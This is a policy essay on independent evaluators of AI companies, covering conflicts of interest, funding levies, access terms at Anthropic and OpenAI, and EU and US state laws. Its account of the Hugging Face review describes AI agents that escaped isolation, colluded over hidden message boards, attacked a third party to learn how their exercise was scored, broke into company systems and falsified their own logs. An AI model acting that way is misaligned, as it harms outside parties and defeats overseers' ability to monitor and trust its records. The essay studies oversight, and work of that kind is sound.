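In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. If Accenture displeased Anthropic, it could therefore lose that work as well as the evaluation contract. According to NPR, the companies' press releases didn't mention this potential conflict. PwC had the same conflict with the banks, though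 it doesn't mean Accenture will be lenient.

The non-profit METR has tried to avoid the problem by refusing payment from AI companies and their employees, so it can't lose a fee by publishing a critical report. But METR says it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and don't charge it for all the computing power it uses.

The model applies to such benefits as well as to fees. Suppose free computing saves an evaluator $300,000 a year, and publishing a critical report would raise the chance of losing it from 5% to 25%. The expected cost of publishing that report is 20% × $300,000 = $60,000, even though no money changes hands. Access to an unreleased model may matter even more because, unlike computing power, it is available only from the company that developed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused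 to sign its non-disparagement agreement, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

METR also discloses that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI companies, and that some of the people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Such relationships could make it hard for an evaluator to write a damning report, even if it refused every gift from the company. METR says it has recently adopted a policy that weighs the skills it needs against the risk of bias.

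Refusing company fees probably reduces an evaluator's dependence on the companies it assesses, but doesn't remove it. METR's disclosures show that it has incentives to be lenient, but not that it has acted on them. The disclosures also help readers decide how much weight to give its reports. An evaluator that disclosed nothing might appear to have fewer conflicts, but it wouldn't deserve more trust for that.

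An evaluator that takes no company money needs another source of funding, usually donors. Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. Donors may also prefer certain findings, as investors do when they pay for ratings. Several donors with different concerns would reduce the pressure to produce those findings, as would long grants that a donor can't cancel over a finding.

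### Levies and pooled funds

The main alternative is to make AI companies pay without letting them decide who receives the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year. Even the lower amount would match the annual budget of the US government's evaluation office. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period.

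The fund would start as a voluntary initiative among the companies, which makes it quick to set up and easy to abandon. Assessors would know that a company could stop contributing if it disliked an assessment, and that with only five contributors, the fund might lose a fifth of its income. Collecting several years' contributions in advance could reduce this risk.

Meta funds its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post, through a trust that it can't revoke. It put in an initial $130 million, intended to last six years. The trust employs the board's members, and Meta can't dismiss them. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The protection is strongest just after a payment and weakens as the money runs out.

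Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, with higher fees for companies whose systems need more work to assess. One of their models is the fee that US drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the FDA's reviews of their products. A company can't withhold this fee because it dislikes a decision, a clear advantage over a voluntary fund. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates goals with the industry, such as how quickly it will review applications. Companies that pay a levy can still collectively influence an assessor if its budget depends on reaching a new agreement with them.

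Another of their models is the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees company auditors. The fee is a good precedent for collecting money but not for choosing assessors, because the board inspects auditors' work while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor.

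### Letting a public body assign the evaluators

Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, a fund administrator would assign evaluators and pay them from the levy. Evaluators would submit a plan and a price. A committee would rule out those without the necessary skills and security, then share the work among the rest by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick the replacement. Evaluators would earn their fee by completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

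The proposal also sets aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat. This funding deserves at least as much attention as the levy, because repeat checks were central to the Gujarat reforms. Such checks would be less reliable for AI, though. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. When two evaluators disagree about a model, the administrator may not be able to tell a lenient evaluator from one that used a different method. Publishing the plan in advance would help, since a second evaluator could at least follow the same steps.

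Assignment would also make evaluators depend on the administrator for work. This would give them a new reason to be lenient if the administrator answers to a government that wants reassuring results, or to exaggerate problems if that government wants to look tough. Kalkar and colleagues would address this with fixed terms and recusal rules for committee members, and published rules for assigning the work.

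A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the experiment needed. According to the head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. Far fewer will be able to test any given danger in the most advanced models. Learning how a developer works also takes time, so an administrator that moved evaluators to a different developer every year would lose much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to get to know the firm.

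The shortage also weakens the penalty for a lenient report. A regulator with 42 auditors can ban a dishonest one and carry on as before, but an administrator with only four organisations able to test for a particular danger would lose a quarter of its capacity to test for it by banning one. The four organisations would know this and have less reason to fear a ban.

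## What outside assessors may see and publish at AI companies

An evaluator who can't open an AI company's records has little to report, whoever pays the fee.

OpenAI and Anthropic, not a government, invited the outsiders who worked inside the two companies in 2026. The companies negotiated terms with each organisation and were free not to invite it again. They would probably raise the same objections to a government panel, so these terms show which kinds of access the panel would need a law to guarantee.

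### Levels of access

| What the assessor can use | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | What can the model do when an outsider gives it a task? | How it behaves in the company's own work |
| Unreleased models and training records | What have models done in training and internal use, and what did training reward? | What managers knew about it |
| Internal documents | What had the company found out, and what did it decide? | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
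| Staff interviews | What do the records mean, and what has the assessor overlooked? | Whether people feel free to talk |
| Internal messages | What did employees tell one another at the time? | Anything they discussed in person or never noticed |

Suppose a company claims that it would notice if one of its models switched off a safety check. An assessor can give the model tasks to learn whether it ever tries. Internal records could show that the model has already switched one off, and a document might give the share of attempts that the company's monitoring missed. An engineer might mention that the monitoring didn't cover one group of computers. Messages could show that somebody complained about this gap in March and got no answer.

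Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Written answers are weaker evidence than existing documents because the company prepares them for the reviewer.

AI companies can let outside assessors see information without letting them publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

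### The review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Many of the exercise's tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the exercise.

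OpenAI let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

The original plan was for two days on site. During that visit and the next, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show what share of the agents joined the attack. The reviewers pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The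 final report estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

The reviewers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages and looking for the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

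Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A transcript of 2 million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the reviewers could only spot-check. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and could not rule out that it had lied. The model's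 judgement has little effect on the numbers of messages and transcripts, but much more on the account of why agents joined the attack.

The records were also open to doubt. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the log showed a different action from the one they took. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but better falsifications would have been harder to find. The BP panel could assume that the equipment had not falsified its own pressure logs. A panel investigating AI agents would want a copy of the logs kept on a system the agents couldn't reach, and the company would have to set up that system before anything went wrong.

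OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, and OpenAI limited the review to events from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded earlier unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned repairs would work. The reviewers couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. A month earlier, METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to training, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

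OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether any important removal had gone unexplained, and it wrote that none had.

METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this worry, because companies couldn't refuse entry.

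### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, three weeks after the review came out, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
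- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions must be subject to a time limit and may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
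- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from wider access. But some evaluators would lose work under the first condition. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic is bringing in, might not qualify because of Accenture's other work with Anthropic.

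### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

In September, both companies promised to give outsiders access like an employee's. In October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on. NDTV carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

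On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

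METR is the only organisation with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review.

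OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, promising them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, versions of models saved during training, and discussions with the engineers responsible. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

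Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, published the fullest terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date in Reuters' account | Four months |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
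| Grounds for redaction | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Describing what is missing | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

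The rule is sensible, since an employee can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. But the BP panel dealt with that risk by letting the company comment on facts while the panel kept the final decision. Under Apollo's terms, the company decides whether the public sees an uncomfortable statement that no documents support.

The other three agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI said the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce will examine what OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour leave out, working with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

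Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That needn't make it less useful for safety, but a government that wants an independent judgement of OpenAI should probably give more weight to the other three.

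Critics complained most about assessors' limited contact with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. In the Hugging Face review, for example, METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the datasets.

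OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The assessors may well have material no outsider has seen before and still lack the ordinary contact with colleagues that "employee-like access" suggests.

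Anthropic's terms are closer to the letter's conditions on staff contact and publication. OpenAI's are arguably closer on the number of organisations, because it has brought in four at once while Anthropic has given full access to one. Critics also doubt that one small team is enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected to Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. He said those banks get whole teams with decades of established practice behind them. Krell's firm sells security services, but the time needed to read the Hugging Face transcripts supports his point, since six people with unlimited access would still see only a sample.

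### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an assessor who can talk to every employee learns little if employees are afraid to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

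Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, he got nothing in writing, and "talking to METR was my job". His post is in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and KJZZ quotes him denying that he ever shared the company's intellectual property.

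OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss the details because they generally keep employment matters private.

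The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had suspected a leak to an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carried by Hindustan Times). Security staff asked the three OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. This proves little, because people delete messages to protect frank conversations from an employer they don't trust as well as to hide leaks. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the three say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

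The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That didn't happen, since METR was one of the four organisations in November. They also feared that colleagues would avoid talking to outsiders, which is harder to test. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak said wrong can't know what is safe to say, so the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI was justified.

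The open letter from the evaluators proposes protection against retaliation for evaluators, but not for the employees who speak to them. When the assessors at Millstone passed an employee's concern to the regulator, they could hide the employee's name from the company. A panel on AI would need a similar channel, along with a written list of what staff may discuss, so that a company couldn't decide afterwards that a conversation had broken its rules.

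### Which secrets the public needs

Companies have three main reasons for withholding information, of which protecting customers' data is the easiest to accept. Readers rarely need to know what a particular customer asked a model, and an assessor can report how often something happened without naming anyone.

Security is a good reason to delay publication when an assessor finds a way past a company's monitoring, because the details could help an attacker. That reason weakens once the company has fixed the fault. Assessors can also be a security risk. Attackers stole an access key for public models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A public panel would need its own secure facilities or would have to work on the company's premises, where the company could more easily see whom its members meet.

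Trade secrets cause the most difficulty, because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and essential to a judgement about risk. Many current models write out their reasoning, which monitors can read. The three dismissed researchers had warned OpenAI about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand. Anyone judging whether monitoring will still work next year would therefore need to know something about the design. Anthropic doesn't show its model architecture even to METR. METR can still observe how a model behaves, but it would be less able to predict how a new design might change that behaviour.

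A law could set separate rules for what a panel may see and what it may publish. Members could examine the architecture under a duty of secrecy and publish only whether it makes monitoring harder, how confident they are and what kind of evidence they have left out. METR has tried something like this with documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read the full text and discussed the redactions in the public version. Readers still have to trust METR, but they have more than the company's word to rely on.

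It also helps to publish what a company changed in response to outsiders' comments. When METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report in May, it released its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences.

Several reports have come out since the companies made their promises. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the test. OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. NPR reports that an outside assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation.

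These reports show that outsiders can publish uncomfortable findings when a company invites them in. They are weak evidence for the new terms, because METR had already published similar reviews of Anthropic under earlier arrangements. Apollo's two reports will be a better test of OpenAI's terms. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they end in March 2027, and readers will then be able to count how often OpenAI declined to confirm what its own employees had said.

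## Expert assessment in AI law

A law can give assessors access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union and several US states have passed laws on outside assessment of AI, but most of these laws don't go nearly that far. California is setting standards for assessors but doesn't require companies to hire them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor but let them choose which one. Only the EU's law lets a public authority pick the experts and demand access for them.

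### The EU's Scientific Panel

*Article 68* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a panel of independent experts to support enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for running the panel.

The panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. Its advice covers how to test the models and which ones pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help if the AI Office agrees that they need it.

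Experts apply through a public call, and the Commission chooses among them. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 experts, the maximum allowed. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

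The independence rule is hard to apply to people whose employers deal with AI companies. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped review the Hugging Face attack, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. Both organisations have access agreements with OpenAI. The regulation restricts an expert's own contracts with a provider but doesn't mention an employer's. The Commission can still keep a member off a task because of a conflict of interest.

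The companies being assessed do not pay panel members. The Commission pays members it appoints to carry out a task, but only if the AI Office requested the work. A member who spends weeks preparing an unrequested warning receives travel expenses at most.

### The argument over national quotas

The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It can make exceptions if a country has no suitable applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. At least four fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, so a panel of 60 can have at most 12 members from elsewhere, including the US, the UK and Canada.

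The main criticism came before the appointments, in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, says national governments pressed the Commission for quotas, using their power to withhold approval of the implementing regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job, and wanted the Commission to use the exception. He preferred leading AI researchers and outside evaluators who had themselves found risks in advanced models, including people in their 20s and 30s with time to do the work.

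The official reason for quotas is to ensure fair geographical representation. Quotas can also bring in members who know how national authorities work, which helps because those authorities enforce parts of the AI Act and can call on the panel. Zenner himself saw the panel as a chance to involve outstanding national experts. Quotas could also make shared assumptions less likely, although members of different nationalities may have trained in the same places.

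The European Commission lists 49 members from the 30 countries and 11 from elsewhere. All 30 countries except Liechtenstein have a member, so the Commission made little use of the exception. But it also appointed several of the evaluators Zenner wanted, and filled only 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationalities. The quotas therefore don't seem to have done the damage he feared, though we would have to compare the members with the rejected applicants to know whether the quotas kept out anyone better.

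### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The process has up to five steps:

- Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without being asked.
- If they need a company's internal information, a rapporteur (the member leading the task) can ask the AI Office to obtain it. At least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must support the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information.
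- The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks. If it agrees, the Commission can request the information from the company.
- At least 31 of the 60 members vote to send the alert, which must give its reasons.
- The AI Office has two weeks to take action or close the alert.

The two-week limits are less strict than they look because the AI Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks don't start until it considers the alert or request complete.

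The panel also depends on the Commission at several points. The Commission appoints the rapporteur, without whom the panel can't request a company's documents. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see those documents. If nobody else has read the evidence, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members who haven't seen it. They have to rely on their colleagues' account, which confidentiality rules may limit. The high threshold protects companies from rash warnings, but combined with the restricted access to evidence, it could also block a justified alert.

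The panel can't make the AI Office act on its warnings. The Office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses to request information, but the implementing regulation doesn't require this when it closes an alert. The panel's opinions and recommendations are normally public, except where they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The publication rule doesn't mention alerts by name, so the public might never learn that the panel had sent one.

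On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on whether humans can still monitor what models do, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. By then, the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists no conclusions from the meeting and no alert. Given the rules on publication, this is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't sent an alert.

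### Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission

The Commission has a separate power under Article 92 of the AI Act to have a model evaluated, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the company's documents aren't enough to establish this. It can do so without waiting for an alert, and can appoint independent experts from the panel or outside it to do the evaluation. Before appointing a panel member, it must consider whether the evaluation would compromise the member's other work for the panel and, if so, reassign the panel work to somebody else.

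The Commission can demand access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. It can also demand documents under Article 91. None of these powers expressly gives the experts a right to interview staff, the kind of access that critics found most lacking in OpenAI's terms.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for refusing access as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

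This is the closest arrangement in AI law so far to the Boeing panel. A public authority sets the question, chooses the experts and can use its own powers to act on their answer. The arrangement may be stronger in one respect, since the Boeing panel couldn't compel the company to supply the figures it asked for. But Congress ordered the Boeing review, while the Commission can decide never to appoint anyone.

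### California's voluntary system

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The statute's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. It sets no deadline for the agency to designate any IVOs, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for organisations to get the designation.

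Developers don't have to use an IVO. Those that do can choose which one and pay it market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law gives IVOs no right of access to a company's models or records, so they will have to negotiate access, as METR and Apollo did. The law also sets no penalty for a developer that gets a bad report.

A developer might still want a good report in case somebody sues it. An early version of the bill would have made certification a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by AI. A later version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but avoids giving them legal protection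 in return for a lenient report.

The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Parson thought a similar mixture helped the ozone panel, but it might work less well here, because the companies might all prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out a covered AI audit in the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will pay an annual fee and give each client a signed report. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general.

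Lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can ask for one once the report is finished.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first US law to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

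Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded final passage, a large developer hires and pays its auditor. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

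The fee rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor after the first year. The ban on financial interests might not cover other business between the auditor and the developer, such as Accenture's work with Anthropic.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or copies, which can slow a large review. The Act protects employees from retaliation when they report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Its list of recipients for these reports doesn't include the auditor, so the Act doesn't settle the problem raised by the dismissals at OpenAI.

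The auditor must report on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets and security, and must explain them as far as it can without revealing what they protect. State officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version, so they may have to judge a company without some of the evidence the auditor reported.

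A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about its safety or breaks its own published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far less than large frontier developers could face in the EU.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* objects that the state has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline them. The law requires auditors to be competent and to have experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety, but the developer is the first to judge their competence. Illinois will make audits compulsory, whereas California will have a register of auditors but won't require developers to use them. Even a combination of the two laws would let the company choose its auditor.

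### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut and Virginia have taken smaller steps. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. They don't mention a duty on developers to take part, a right of access, a source of payment or a penalty for a bad result.

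Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April, authorises the state's technology and science commission to study whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful. The study does not subject any company to assessment, but it could still be worthwhile given the shortage of qualified evaluators.

### One developer under each law

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion offers a frontier model in Europe and in all four states. On 1 February 2027, a former employee claims that the company's monitoring system misses a third of its agents' attempts to get around safety checks. The company denies this and refuses to let anyone examine the system.

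| Law | What it could compel | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU, acting without the panel | Documents, then access to the model for experts the Commission appoints | As soon as the Commission decides to act |
| EU, after a qualified alert | The same | If a complete alert arrives on 1 March 2027, the AI Office decides by 15 March whether to act |
| California | Nothing from the developer; auditors must register | Registration is compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
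| Illinois, incident reports | A report within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident | From 2027 |
| Illinois, audit | An auditor of the company's choice, and a redacted public report | From 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut | No duty on the developer in the account by Kalkar and colleagues | – |
| Virginia | Nothing from the developer | – |

The EU can act first. The Commission could ask for the monitoring records in February and then have experts test whether the model evades the system. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, so an answer could still take months. If the experts confirmed the claim, the Commission could require better monitoring. If the company had broken the rules or refused access, the maximum fine would be 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million.

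The route is less certain if the company uses the model only in-house. The AI Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so the company could argue that the Commission has no power over this one. Illinois law covers internal use more explicitly, requiring developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models in-house and regularly send the state a summary.

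In Illinois, a gap in monitoring isn't by itself a critical safety incident. A company would have to report an incident if a model had deceived it to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But a company whose monitoring misses a third of such attempts may not know that one has occurred.

The audit could start 11 months after the former employee's claim. If the auditor delivered a report on 1 June 2028, the public would see a redacted copy by 1 July, 17 months after the claim. The result might depend on what the company had promised in its framework. If it had committed to detecting 95% of attempts, an auditor who found that it detected only two thirds should report a serious failure. If it had said only that it monitors its agents, the auditor could criticise the system and still find substantial compliance. The attorney general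 could sue over the broken 95% promise for up to $1 million, or 0.01% of the company's annual revenue.

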